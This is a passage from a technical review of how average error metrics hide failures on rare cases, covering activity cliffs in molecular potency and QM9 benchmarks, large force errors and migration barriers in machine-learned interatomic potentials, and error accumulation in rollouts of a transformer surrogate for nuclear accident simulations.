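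Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the overall RMSE includes the errors on cliff compounds. Where cliff compounds make up about half of the test set, they contribute at least half of the overall squared error, so the two scores almost have to rise and fall together. Averaging dilutes these errors much less than it would dilute failures on 1% of the inputs. The 24 methods also include weak baselines that do badly on every kind of molecule, which raises the correlation, but a chemist usually chooses among the best few. On the other hand, some of the disagreement between the two scores on CLK4 may be chance, because only about 13 of its 149 test molecules are cliff compounds, and an RMSE from so few molecules is noisy.

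The cliff gap is also hard to interpret. A test molecule counts as a cliff compound when its measured potency differs greatly from that of a similar molecule, so the group will include faulty measurements as well as real cliffs. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed molecules whose repeated measurements disagreed badly, but they acknowledge that undetectable noise may remain. Even a model that predicted every true potency correctly would score worse on cliff compounds if their measurements contained more errors.

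Some test sets contain no cliffs. Szostek and colleagues trained models to find molecules that act against lung cancer cells and put every molecule from a cliff pair in the training set so that no pair would be split. They say this made the test set easier and their overall scores too optimistic.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Models have improved since 2022, but most still do worse on cliff compounds. Kim and colleagues designed GraphCliff to preserve small structural differences. In each layer, a bypass carries information about an atom's immediate surroundings past the long-range mixing step, and a learned gate controls how much long-range information the atom receives. For the CH₂ molecule that Chemprop got wrong by 0.68 log units, GraphCliff's error was 0.02.

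Kim and colleagues chose that single pair as an illustration. Across all 30 targets, the improvement is much smaller. The table gives mean RMSEs in log units for GraphCliff and six of the models they compared it with. The last column is the cliff RMSE minus the RMSE on other compounds.

| Model | All compounds | Cliff compounds | Other compounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCliff | 0.665 | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.138 |
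| Support vector machine with fingerprints | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.629 | 0.122 |
| Chemprop | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| LSTM (reads SMILES strings) | 0.742 | 0.871 | 0.678 | 0.193 |
| SCAGE | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.789 | 0.024 |
| MPNN | 1.094 | 1.120 | 1.087 | 0.033 |
| KPGT | 1.972 | 1.941 | 1.992 | −0.051 |

GraphCliff has the lowest overall error, but the support vector machine's error on cliff compounds is lower than GraphCliff's, by only 0.006 log units. Choosing a model by overall error matters more further down the ranking. The LSTM has a lower overall error than SCAGE (0.742 versus 0.800) but a higher error on cliff compounds (0.871 versus 0.813).

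A model can have a small gap between its errors on cliff compounds and on other compounds because it predicts both poorly. KPGT does slightly better on cliff compounds than on the others, but it is the worst model in the table on both. The gap is therefore informative only when reported with the errors themselves.

When Kim and colleagues removed the gate from GraphCliff, overall RMSE rose by 9.0% and cliff RMSE by 5.4%, so the gate helps with ordinary molecules at least as much as with cliffs. The researchers describe the gain as a general improvement in how the network represents molecules.

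Training on far more molecules has not closed the gap either. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (Burns, Zalte and colleagues, 2025) introduced CheMeleon, a graph network first trained on a million molecules to predict 1,613 quantities that software can calculate from structure alone. The team then trained it further on each MoleculeACE target. Of the seven models compared, CheMeleon was best or statistically tied for best on 29 of the 30 full test sets and on all 30 sets of cliff compounds. But it had both top overall accuracy and no significant cliff gap on only four targets. Burns and colleagues observe that CheMeleon's internal representation places similar molecules close together, which makes cliff pairs hard to separate.

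Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues (2026) improved on that result in *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties*. They passed CheMeleon's representations to TabPFN, a model already trained on artificial data tables. TabPFN takes the training molecules and their known potencies as input and predicts the potencies of other molecules without further training. Among the models compared, this combination was best or tied for best on all 30 targets, while CheMeleon itself was best or tied on 11. Yet the combination had a significant cliff gap on 28 of the 30 targets, compared with 26 for CheMeleon.

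The counts show that the most accurate models on this benchmark are still consistently worse on its cliff compounds, but the difference between 2 and 4 doesn't mean that TabPFN handles cliffs worse. Both teams repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds but kept the same test molecules, so their significance tests account only for how much a model varies from run to run. A model that gives almost the same predictions every time will have a significant gap even if the gap is tiny. Five runs on one set of cliff compounds also can't show how large the gap would be on another set.

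The training objective can also change which model looks best. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, compared graph networks trained on absolute error alone with networks trained with five contrastive losses, which push molecules with different potencies apart in the network's internal representation. In their main network, absolute error and one contrastive loss did best on the full test sets, while other contrastive losses did slightly better on cliff compounds, with cliff RMSEs of 0.762 and 0.766. The contrastive losses did separate molecules by potency internally, but Surendran and Miranda-Quintana saw "no clear gains" in the predictions. Their best cliff RMSEs are close to those of GraphCliff and the support vector machine.

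### CliffSplit and the ranking of models on QM9

MoleculeACE covers only potency and divides molecules into two groups. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other properties and to degrees of severity. Its largest data set is QM9, which contains computed properties of about 134,000 small molecules. It uses three of those properties: the energy of the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO), the energy of the lowest unoccupied one (LUMO), and the gap between the two. It also uses three smaller sets of measurements: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy of dissolving in water) and Lipophilicity (how readily a molecule moves from water into an oily liquid).

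Their method, CliffSplit, begins by giving each pair of molecules a cliff score:

C = sᵅ · rᵝ

Here s is the pair's Tanimoto similarity, and r is its rank by property difference, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The exponents α and β set how much each factor counts. The score is meant to be high only for pairs that are similar in structure but far apart in property value. Hu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring pairs and limit how many pairs each molecule can appear in, so that a few molecules with many partners don't dominate.

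The next step is to divide the molecules into training and test sets so that no cliff pair has both molecules in the test set and as many pairs as possible have one molecule in each set. The aim is for test molecules to resemble training molecules whose values are misleading.

Finally, CliffSplit sorts the test molecules by severity. In the formal definition, each cliff pair belongs to one of four severity levels, and a test molecule takes the highest level among its pairs with training molecules. For the experiments, Hu and colleagues describe a different rule. They give test molecule i the score

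D(i) = max over j of sᵢⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|

where j runs over its training partners, and they divide the test molecules into quartiles by this score, from Q1 (mildest) to Q4 (most severe). The ratio of the MAE in Q4 to the MAE in Q1 then measures how much a model's error grows with severity.

In tests of five neural networks on the three QM9 properties, the error rose from each quartile to the next in all 15 combinations. The error in Q4 was 1.15 to 2.60 times the error in Q1, with a median of 1.27. The results for HOMO energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), show how an average can conceal these differences.

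| Model | Average MAE | MAE in Q1 | MAE in Q4 | Q4/Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GotenNet | 18.97 | 11.14 | 28.96 | 2.60 |
| ViSNet | 20.04 | 17.76 | 22.85 | 1.29 |
| MoleculeFormer | 21.25 | 18.55 | 24.45 | 1.32 |
| EMPP | 22.75 | 20.14 | 25.36 | 1.26 |
| Uni-Mol | 29.43 | 26.03 | 32.24 | 1.24 |

GotenNet has the lowest average error but the second-highest error in the hardest quartile (Q4). Its average is lowest because it is so accurate on the easiest molecules. Someone who worked only with molecules like those in Q4 would do better with ViSNet, whose error there is 21% lower than GotenNet's.

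GotenNet may also have a few very large errors. In companion runs, the correlation between its predictions and the true HOMO energies was 0.854, compared with 0.997 for ViSNet and EMPP. A few extreme errors can lower a correlation while hardly changing the MAE, so comparing the models' RMSEs would help check for them.

### Whether the QM9 quartiles measure cliffs

The HOMO results show that the model with the best average can be among the worst on part of the test set. They are much weaker evidence that cliffs are the reason, because most of the QM9 pairs are not similar molecules. The mean Tanimoto similarity is 0.04 in the mildest quartile of pairs and only 0.11 in the most severe. MoleculeACE requires a similarity of 0.9 on at least one measure, and Hu and colleagues' ESOL quartiles average between 0.62 and 0.92. Two molecules that share a tenth of their substructures can have very different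 properties without violating the similar-property principle, and the smoothness inequality places little restriction on a model at a distance of 0.9.

The cliffs in QM9 are widespread rather than local. For the HOMO–LUMO gap, the final set has 2.59 million cliff pairs, and 98% of the molecules in QM9 belong to at least one pair.

On QM9, CliffSplit separates fewer cliff pairs between the training and test sets than a random split would, contrary to its designers' intention. Hu and colleagues put 80% of the molecules in the training set, 10% in a validation set for tuning, and 10% in the test set. A random split in these proportions would put one molecule in training and the other in the test set for about 16% of cliff pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.1). CliffSplit does so for between 5.7% and 8.5%. The method works much better on the three small data sets, where it separates between 54% and 59% of cliff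 pairs.

The severity score adds a selection effect. Hu and colleagues write that the severity grouping uses no information from the test set, but D(i) includes yᵢ, the test molecule's true value. A molecule with an unusually high or low HOMO energy differs from almost all its partners, so it tends to get a high score whether or not it has a close relative. Models often do worse on extreme values anyway, so some of the difference between Q1 and Q4 comes from how the molecules were sorted.

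For some models, the score also predicts individual errors poorly. In the companion runs for HOMO, the rank correlation between a molecule's severity and its error was −0.04 for EMPP and 0.01 for ViSNet, although both had higher average errors in Q4 than in Q1. The correlation was 0.43 for GotenNet and 0.53 for Uni-Mol.

The study reports inconsistent test set sizes. Its summary of the QM9 splits lists 13,388 test molecules for each property, but its plots of the property distributions show 50,000. It gives the size of the FreeSolv test set as 67 molecules in one place and 96 in another. The summary also lists no cliff pairs with both molecules in the test set, while the companion analysis of HOMO covers more than 330,000 test–test pairs. It is therefore unclear which split produced which results.

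The small data sets contain more convincing cliffs, but far fewer of them. On Lipophilicity, the average similarity of the pairs ranges from 0.66 to 0.78 across the quartiles. All five models have errors 1.37 to 1.79 times as high in Q4 as in Q1, which agrees with MoleculeACE, though the result is based on 127 cliff pairs. ESOL has a weaker trend, with ratios of 1.07 to 1.39 from 41 pairs.

The FreeSolv results show the opposite trend. Three of the five ratios are below 1, with a low of 0.72, and all five models had lower errors on cliff molecules than on the rest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is plausible with only 19 pairs, but the same noise would make a result in the expected direction just as unreliable.

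### What CliffLoss gained

Hu and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors at cliffs by changing how models learn. Ordinary training on MAE counts every molecule equally, so the few in severe cliffs have little influence. CliffLoss gives them more weight. Before training, it assigns each molecule a severity sᵢ, based on the training molecules that are similar to it but have very different values. The model then minimizes

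(1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| + λ · (1/N) Σ sᵢ · |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

where N is the number of training molecules. This is the same as giving molecule i a weight of 1 + λsᵢ.

After each validation check during training, the method compares the errors in Q4 and Q1, raising λ if Q4 is worse and lowering it if Q1 is worse. The value of λ starts at 0.1 and stays between 0.025 and 0.4, so a molecule with a severity of 1 never counts more than 1.4 times as much as one with a severity of 0.

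Errors fell for every model that Hu and colleagues tested. On QM9, the average MAE fell by 4% to 17%. The largest improvement was for GotenNet on HOMO energy, from 18.97 to 15.8 meV. On Lipophilicity, Uni-Mol's MAE fell by 9.7%, and its ratio of Q4 to Q1 fell from 1.78 to 1.25. Most of the gain came from the extra weight itself, and adjusting λ during training added little.

It is less clear whether CliffLoss reduced the gap between severe and mild cases. For GotenNet on HOMO energy, Hu and colleagues report that the ratio fell from 2.60 to 2.27. But their quartile errors with CliffLoss, 9.2 meV in Q1 and 24.6 meV in Q4, give a ratio of 2.67, slightly higher than before. For the other four models on HOMO, the reported ratios also fall, while the ratios calculated from the quartile errors rise a little. In each case the error fell by a larger percentage in the easiest quartile than in the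 hardest. For LUMO and the HOMO–LUMO gap, the quartile errors do imply a lower ratio for every model, but the decreases are at most about 4%.

On QM9, CliffLoss improved the models overall but gave little extra benefit to the molecules it was meant to help. Part of the improvement may have come from something other than the cliff scores. Hu and colleagues compared training with no extra weights, with a fixed λ and with an adjustable λ. Training with the same weights shuffled among the molecules would show how much the cliff scores contributed.

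## Rare atomic configurations that decide the outcome of a simulation

Simulating a material takes millions of predictions for the same atoms as they move, and the outcome can depend on very few of those predictions. An atom in a crystal spends almost all of its time vibrating around one site. It diffuses by squeezing past its neighbours into another site, which happens rarely and quickly. A model that predicts the vibrations well but these moves badly will have a low average error, even though the diffusion rate it gives may be far off.

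Machine-learning interatomic potentials compute the total energy E of a set of atoms from their positions and chemical elements (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025, *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*). The force on an atom at position r is −∂E/∂r, so it pushes the atom towards lower energy. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces, moves every atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step usually covers one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so a simulation of one nanosecond takes at least half a million steps.

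Developers usually train these potentials on density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that computes a material's energy from the density of its electrons. DFT works for almost any material, but it is slow. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,000 seconds per atom per step on one processor, compared with about 0.0001 seconds for the faster machine-learned potentials. In most of the studies below, "error" means the difference from DFT results, which themselves differ from experiment.

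### Why most test atoms are easy

The energy an atom needs to hop from one site to the next is called the migration barrier, E_b. The share of its vibrations that end in a hop is roughly exp(−E_b/k_BT), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature k_BT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so with a barrier of 0.3 eV only about one vibration in 110,000 ends in a hop. Random snapshots of such a material would show almost no atoms in the middle of a hop.

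The same formula makes the simulated diffusion rate very sensitive to the energy at the top of the barrier. At room temperature, atoms hop about seven times as often as they should if a potential makes the barrier 0.05 eV too low, and about 700 times as often if it makes the barrier 0.17 eV too low.

Training data often have the same imbalance. Many structures in the large databases come from relaxations, in which a program shifts the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) classes an atom as far from equilibrium if the DFT force on it exceeds 1 eV per ångström (eV/Å). Only 6.1% of the atoms in MPTrj, a widely used collection of relaxations, are far from equilibrium by this definition, compared with 26.8% in MatPES, a newer collection that includes many structures from simulations of moving atoms.

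### Eleven potentials on one set of forces

Amirian and colleagues tested eleven foundation potentials, each trained on a large collection of materials to cover much of the periodic table. They argue that the many atoms near equilibrium dilute the errors on the few atoms that matter most, and call this the "dilution effect".

For each atom, the researchers measured the difference in size between the predicted and true forces, and the angle between them. The table gives the size errors on MatPES, in eV/Å, so a predicted force of the right size but in the opposite direction would have an error of zero.

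| Model | Trained on MatPES | MAE | RMSE | MAE without errors above 1 | Atoms with errors above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MatPES | yes | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.25% |
| DPA4 | no | 0.15 | 2.16 | 0.11 | 1.64% |
| GRACE | no | 0.16 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 2.08% |
| Orb | no | 0.17 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 2.00% |
| TensorNet-MatPES | yes | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.15 | 1.20% |
| MatterSim | undisclosed | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.17 | 2.65% |
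| M3GNet-MatPES | yes | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.17 | 2.35% |
| MACE | no | 0.23 | 1.93 | 0.17 | 3.44% |
| CHGNet | no | 0.31 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 5.71% |
| M3GNet | no | 0.44 | 1.49 | 0.26 | 10.79% |
| UMA | no | 0.56 | 7.93 | 0.12 | 2.69% |

UMA has the highest MAE in the table, 0.56 eV/Å. Without the 2.69% of atoms whose errors exceed 1 eV/Å, its MAE falls to 0.12 eV/Å, one of the lowest. Those few atoms therefore contribute about 0.44 eV/Å of the overall MAE, roughly four fifths, and their average error works out at about 16 eV/Å.

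UMA is more accurate on ordinary atoms than most of its rivals, but a user who relied on the MAE would conclude that it is poor on them. The same user might prefer MACE, whose MAE is less than half of UMA's, without learning that MACE has more atoms with errors above 1 eV/Å. UMA's failures are far larger, though, and it has the largest share of atoms with errors above 5 eV/Å, at 0.65%.

UMA stands out only in its RMSE, not in its ratio of RMSE to MAE. Its ratio is 14.2, close to DPA4's 14.4 and MACE-MatPES's 13.8. Even the lowest of the eleven ratios, M3GNet's 3.4, is far above the 1.25 of normally distributed errors, so every potential has a small share of very large errors.

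For every potential, the MAE for atoms far from equilibrium was about twice the overall MAE. M3GNet's was 0.98 eV/Å, compared with 0.44 overall, which implies about 0.24 for atoms near equilibrium. If its error in each group stayed the same, its overall MAE on a test set with MPTrj's mix of atoms would be a third lower, at 0.29.

Distance from equilibrium explains only some of the failures, though. Near-equilibrium atoms accounted for 43.4% of UMA's errors above 0.5 eV/Å and 30.3% of M3GNet's. All eleven potentials also predicted the direction of the force better far from equilibrium, where UMA's average angle error was 12°, compared with 28° overall. Forces are weaker near equilibrium, so a small error can change their direction by a large angle.

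Those weak forces matter when researchers relax a structure, because the relaxation usually continues until the forces are below 0.001 to 0.01 eV/Å. The potentials predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for between 4.6% of atoms (M3GNet) and 19.7% (DPA4). When the direction also had to be within 1°, the range fell to between 0.5% and 4.7%. Improving these predictions would hardly change the MAE, because their errors are already so small.

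The table can't serve as a ranking, because three of the potentials were trained on the same MatPES data. Amirian and colleagues therefore repeated the test on about 117,000 randomly distorted structures from another collection, OMat24. On these far-from-equilibrium structures, the MAEs of the three MatPES-trained potentials rose from 0.16–0.43 eV/Å to 0.51–0.70 eV/Å. The four potentials trained on OMat24 data, including UMA, now had the lowest MAEs, 0.10–0.20 eV/Å. UMA's very large errors did not appear, so testing it only on data like its training data would have missed them, whichever metric was used. Amirian and colleagues don't know what causes the errors on MatPES.

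### From forces to energy rankings and ion migration

Amirian and colleagues then tested the same potentials on two tasks that materials scientists use them for. One was to rank different arrangements of the same elements in a crystal by energy to find the most stable one. The test had 305 groups of 20 arrangements each, in selenium or tellurium compounds, where energies can differ by only a few meV per atom.

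Ranking atomic arrangements by stability depends only on the differences between their energies. A potential that overestimates every energy by 50 meV per atom has an MAE of 50 meV per atom but still ranks every arrangement correctly. A potential with an MAE of 10 meV per atom can get the order wrong if its errors vary from one arrangement to the next. M3GNet had a lower energy MAE than UMA (56 versus 65 meV per atom), but it ordered more pairs incorrectly (48.1% versus 37.6%), which is barely better than guessing. Orb identified the most stable arrangement most often, in 25.2% of groups, compared with 5% for guessing.

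Small force errors caused part of the problem here, and dilution was not the main cause. The errors led the potentials to relax the atoms into slightly wrong positions before the comparison. When given structures that DFT had already relaxed, GRACE found the most stable arrangement in 58.7% of groups instead of 24.9%.

The other task was to find the migration barriers on 154 paths along which lithium or sodium ions move through solids. The researchers used the nudged elastic band method, which places a chain of intermediate structures between the start and end of a hop and adjusts them until they follow the lowest-energy route. The average barrier error ranged from about 0.05 eV for GRACE, UMA and Orb to 0.17 eV for M3GNet-MatPES. In the earlier example, errors of these sizes made the hopping rate wrong by factors of about 7 and 700. On 3% to 10% of the paths, the potentials did not produce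 a normal energy hill between the two sites.

UMA had the worst force MAE but was among the three best at predicting barriers. MACE-MatPES had the best force MAE, but its barrier error was about twice UMA's. For the seven other potentials that, as far as their developers have disclosed, were not trained on MatPES, force MAE was a fair guide to barrier error. The five with force MAEs of 0.23 eV/Å or less had barrier errors of 0.05 to 0.07 eV, while CHGNet and M3GNet were clearly worse on both measures. Force MAE was a poor guide only where a few huge errors inflated it or the model had been trained on the test data.

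Barrier errors also don't always spoil a simulation. In preliminary simulations of lithium moving through the solid Li₃YCl₆, several potentials gave activation energies (a measure of how strongly diffusion depends on temperature) close to those from DFT-based simulations. Amirian and colleagues suggest that quantities averaged over many hops may be less sensitive to errors on single paths. However, averaging can't remove errors that all have the same sign, and most of the potentials tended to underestimate barriers. The simulated diffusion rates also fluctuated considerably.

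### Earlier evidence: diffusion and the 112 materials

Liu and colleagues (2023) had already found that potentials trained for a single material could have low average errors but still do badly on rare events such as diffusion. According to Jacobs and colleagues, large errors in migration barriers remained even when the training data included defects, such as missing atoms. Training on defects does not necessarily cover migration, because a crystal with an empty site at rest is a different arrangement from one in which a neighbouring atom is halfway into that site. Liu and colleagues proposed measuring force errors separately on the atoms involved in rare events.

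A year later, Kang, Purcell and colleagues looked for similar failures across 112 materials in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2024). They trained potentials on random snapshots from existing DFT simulations of up to 60 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and tested them on other snapshots. The MAEs were very low for every material, below 1 meV per atom for energy and below 0.01 eV/Å for forces. Yet for ten of the materials, the potentials incorrectly predicted whether the atoms could settle into a second, less stable arrangement. The average errors for those ten were no higher than for the others.

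At room temperature, atoms in copper iodide occasionally leave their sites and form defects, which cut the material's thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5. In DFT simulations, these defects appeared only after more than 35 picoseconds, if at all. Kang and colleagues trained a machine-learning potential on a simulation in which no defects had formed, as someone unaware of them might do. They then ran 30 one-nanosecond simulations with the potential, and none produced a defect.

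The potentials for the other nine materials had the opposite fault of predicting a stable arrangement that does not exist in DFT. In a simulation of silver gallium selenide (AgGaSe₂), atoms moved into the false arrangement after 480 picoseconds. The false arrangement distorted the predicted vibrations even in simulations where the atoms never reached it. For both materials, the potentials matched DFT in a standard check of small vibrations around the resting positions, because the check doesn't move the atoms far enough to reveal the problem.

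Kang and colleagues corrected the potentials with active learning, which chooses new training data where the model seems least certain. They trained six versions of each potential and ran a simulation using the average of the six versions' forces. A snapshot became a candidate for a new DFT calculation if the versions disagreed about it unusually strongly and its energy was low enough to be realistic. In each round, they added 30 such calculations to the training data and retrained the potentials. After five rounds, the copper iodide potential reproduced the missing arrangement.

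For AgGaSe₂, adding random snapshots up to a total of 300 lowered the energy MAE but did not remove the false arrangement. Active learning guided by disagreement in force predictions removed it but sharply raised the MAE, although the MAE stayed below 0.5 meV per atom. Someone choosing between the two potentials by MAE would therefore have picked the faulty one.

Ten out of 112 is probably a minimum, because active learning can correct only the failures that its simulations encounter. When Kang and colleagues tried two other measures of disagreement on AgGaSe₂, neither set of simulations reached the false arrangement, so active learning never corrected it.

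### Whether a lower force error gives better simulations

These studies were designed to find failures, so they can't show how often a low average error does indicate accurate simulations. Jacobs and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a lower RMSE generally brings better predictions of material properties, provided the training data are diverse and relevant. This must be true in the limit of zero error, where a potential would give the same results as DFT. But real potentials have some error, which may fall on the configurations that control the property. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a potential with a very low RMSE that gets the energy of a lithium ion in mid-hop wrong, and therefore gives the wrong diffusion rate.

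Older work supports the optimistic view when the training data cover the events of interest. *Moment Tensor Potentials as a Promising Tool to Study Diffusion Processes* (Novoselov, Yanilkin and colleagues, 2018) studied potentials whose training configurations were selected automatically during a simulation. Their predicted rates of vacancy diffusion in aluminium, molybdenum and silicon agreed well with DFT-level calculations. *A framework for a generalisation analysis of machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) found that errors in the shape and energy of silicon crystals with missing atoms shrank as the test RMSE fell, as its theory predicted.

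The broadest recent test is *Dyna-Mat*, by Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026). They ran DFT simulations of 17 materials at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 kelvin and repeated each with 15 foundation potentials. They then compared the distances between atoms, the frequencies at which the atoms vibrate, and the pressure. Potentials with a lower force RMSE also tended to have lower errors in distances and frequencies, and both correlations were strong. Errors in pressure had little relation to the force RMSE. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the potentials' large training sets contain inaccurate values for stress, from which pressure is calculated.

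The relationship was weaker among the better potentials. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by training data, and the median force RMSE fell from 0.166 eV/Å in the first group to 0.106, 0.063 and 0.054 in the others. The error in distances between atoms fell mainly from the first group to the second, then barely changed while the force RMSE halved. The error in vibrations kept falling, from about 25% to 17%, though by less at each step. Some of the correlation may reflect general progress, since newer models tend to be better on every measure.

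Models could still be badly wrong on individual materials. The larger version of UMA had an error of 21.5% in the distances between atoms in the alloy Pt₃Co, compared with 12.2% for the worst model in the oldest group. This was partly because the simulation fixed the crystal at its experimental size, which was far from the size UMA predicts. The smaller version of UMA had the same problem, and letting it adjust the crystal's size first brought the pressure back to a reasonable level.

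Dyna-Mat's simulations lasted about 20 picoseconds, which is too short to reveal either of Kang and colleagues' main examples. The copper iodide defects formed after 35 picoseconds, and the false AgGaSe₂ arrangement appeared after 480. Interatomic distances and vibration frequencies are also averages over all the atoms, so a few atoms in unusual positions hardly affect them. The strong correlations are good evidence that force RMSE tracks properties that depend on typical atoms, but they provide little information about diffusion or defect formation.

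In *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026) trained models to imitate simple formulas for the forces in argon, copper and silicon, which avoided computationally demanding DFT calculations. Because they knew the formulas, they could check a model against the correct values at any distance between atoms, including distances that rarely occur in a simulation. They tested an older type of neural network, a linear model called ACE and a modern graph network called MACE.

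For argon, the older network had a lower force RMSE than MACE, but it failed to learn that atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, and some of its simulations became unstable. Atoms in the test structures probably came that close too rarely for the mistake to affect the RMSE. MACE reproduced the formula well. The result shows that two models with practically the same RMSE can behave very differently in a simulation. It doesn't show that the ranking by RMSE was badly wrong, because all the errors on argon were tiny and Sandberg and colleagues consider the differences between models insignificant.

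In silicon, the model with the lowest force RMSE was also the best. MACE's error was less than a tenth of either other model's, and MACE reproduced the structure of the liquid well. But ACE also reproduced that structure well despite its much larger force errors, while the older network again showed signs of instability.

A low error also carries over better to new materials that closely resemble the training data. Maździarz (2026), in *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative*, compared seven foundation potentials with classical ones, whose formulas come from physical reasoning, on sheets of material one or a few atoms thick. The foundation potentials had been trained mostly on three-dimensional crystals. A classical potential had the lowest total percentage error for molybdenum disulfide and for silicon, though only narrowly, and a foundation potential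 had the lowest for germanium and tin.

In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026), 50 developers and users of these methods call the test-set RMSE "necessary but rarely sufficient". They point out that a defect, a reactive site or an atom in transition can dominate the physics while adding almost nothing to the overall RMSE, and they want researchers to always report the distribution of errors. Testing the simulated property directly would be better, but for many properties, including reaction rates, computing a DFT reference value would take too much computer time.

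A low RMSE on every test set is not necessary. Behler and colleagues themselves note that a potential with a mediocre RMSE can be adequate when its errors cancel or average out, and ACE's results for liquid silicon fit that description. UMA's case is different. It had the worst RMSE of the eleven potentials on MatPES, but the errors on the few atoms responsible evidently mattered little for the ion migration paths, where UMA was among the best.

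## When predictions feed back into the model: nuclear accidents and molecular dynamics

A force test always gives an interatomic potential the true positions of the atoms. In a simulation, the potential's own forces move the atoms, so an error at one step changes the input to the next. Many forecasts also use each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. A long forecast or simulation of this kind is called a rollout. The one-step error is the error when every prediction starts from true data, and a low average one-step error doesn't guarantee a good rollout.

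### How the same one-step error can lead to different forecasts

A simple equation shows why:

eₜ₊₁ = g · eₜ + ε

Here eₜ is the error at step t, ε is the new error the model adds at each step, and g is the factor by which the old error shrinks or grows. In a one-step test, eₜ is always zero, so the test measures ε but not g.

If ε is constant and the rollout starts from true data, the error after t steps is ε(1 − gᵗ)/(1 − g), or tε when g is 1. The table shows this error for three models that all have a one-step error of 0.003.

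| g | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 279 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 0.837 |
| 1.02 | 0.033 | 0.937 | 37.5 |

With g at 0.9, old errors fade and the total levels off at ε/(1 − g), or 0.03. With g at 1, the errors add up without fading. With g at 1.02, every error grows by 2% per step and the forecast diverges. Even a ten-step rollout would barely distinguish the last two models.

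Real errors also differ in sign, so they partly cancel. If g is 1 and the signs are random and independent, the typical error grows as √t and reaches only about 0.05 after 279 steps. In a real model, g also varies. It may be below 1 in familiar states and above 1 in states that the training data didn't cover, and a rollout can drift from familiar states into unfamiliar ones.

### A 72-hour forecast of a nuclear accident

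*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal et al., 2026) measured this effect on a model that imitates MAAP, a program that simulates severe accidents in nuclear power plants. MAAP is too slow for studies that need tens of thousands of accident sequences. The researchers had 11,000 MAAP simulations of a total loss of component cooling water in an OPR1000 reactor. Each covered 72 hours, and they differed in which safety systems worked and when the operators took emergency measures. The researchers held out 1,100 of them for testing.

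Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads the last ten states of the plant and predicts the state 15 minutes later. A state consists of ten pressures, temperatures and water levels, each scaled to a range of 0 to 1, plus ten on/off signals for safety systems and emergency measures. In a rollout, the model starts from ten true states and makes 279 predictions in a row, using its own outputs as inputs. It still receives the true on/off signals throughout, which helps it a lot. When the researchers froze those signals at their starting values in a test of an earlier version, the median R² fell to −4.68.

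The one-step MAE was 0.0030, or 0.3% of a variable's range. Over rollouts of 279 steps, the MAE was 0.0257, which is 8.7 times as high before rounding. This growth is modest. If every error carried over in full, the average error over the rollout would be 140 times the one-step error if all the errors had the same sign, and about 11 times if their signs were random. The errors therefore mostly cancelled or faded on average.

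The average conceals large differences between accidents. Jeong and colleagues computed R² separately for each of the 1,100 test scenarios. The median was 0.938, and 18.9% of scenarios scored 0.99 or more. But 3.2% scored below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than a flat line at each variable's mean. A few very bad scenarios pulled the mean R² down to 0.836. These figures come from one training run. Over four runs with different random seeds, the median averaged 0.947, and an average of 3.8% of scenarios scored below zero, ranging from 30 to 53 scenarios per run.

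### Same one-step error, three times as many failures

The researchers had trained an earlier version of the model only on true inputs. They trained the newer version with scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the latest measurements in the input with the model's own prediction of them. The probability of a replacement rose from zero to one half during training, so the model learned to continue from slightly wrong states.

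| Measure | Trained on true inputs only | Trained with scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One-step MAE | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Rollout MAE | 0.0413 | 0.0257 |
| Median R² | 0.899 | 0.938 |
| Mean R² | 0.604 | 0.836 |
| Scenarios with R² below 0 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios with R² of 0.99 or more | 23.0% | 18.9% |

The two versions would score about the same on a one-step test. In the equation, they have about the same ε, but the second has a lower g. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scheduled sampling, because the two training procedures also differed in other settings, such as the maximum length of training. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though, because four other models trained only on true inputs failed on 11.2% to 17.2% of scenarios.

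Shortening the time step lowered the one-step error but made the rollouts worse. For models trained on true inputs only, the one-step MAE fell from 0.0070 with hourly steps to 0.0022 with five-minute steps, because a plant changes less in five minutes than in an hour. But a 72-hour forecast then needs about twelve times as many steps, each with about a third of the error. The five-minute models had the most failed rollouts, with 21% to 30% of scenarios below zero, depending on how many past states the model received as input. At longer time steps, the share was between 5% and 20%.

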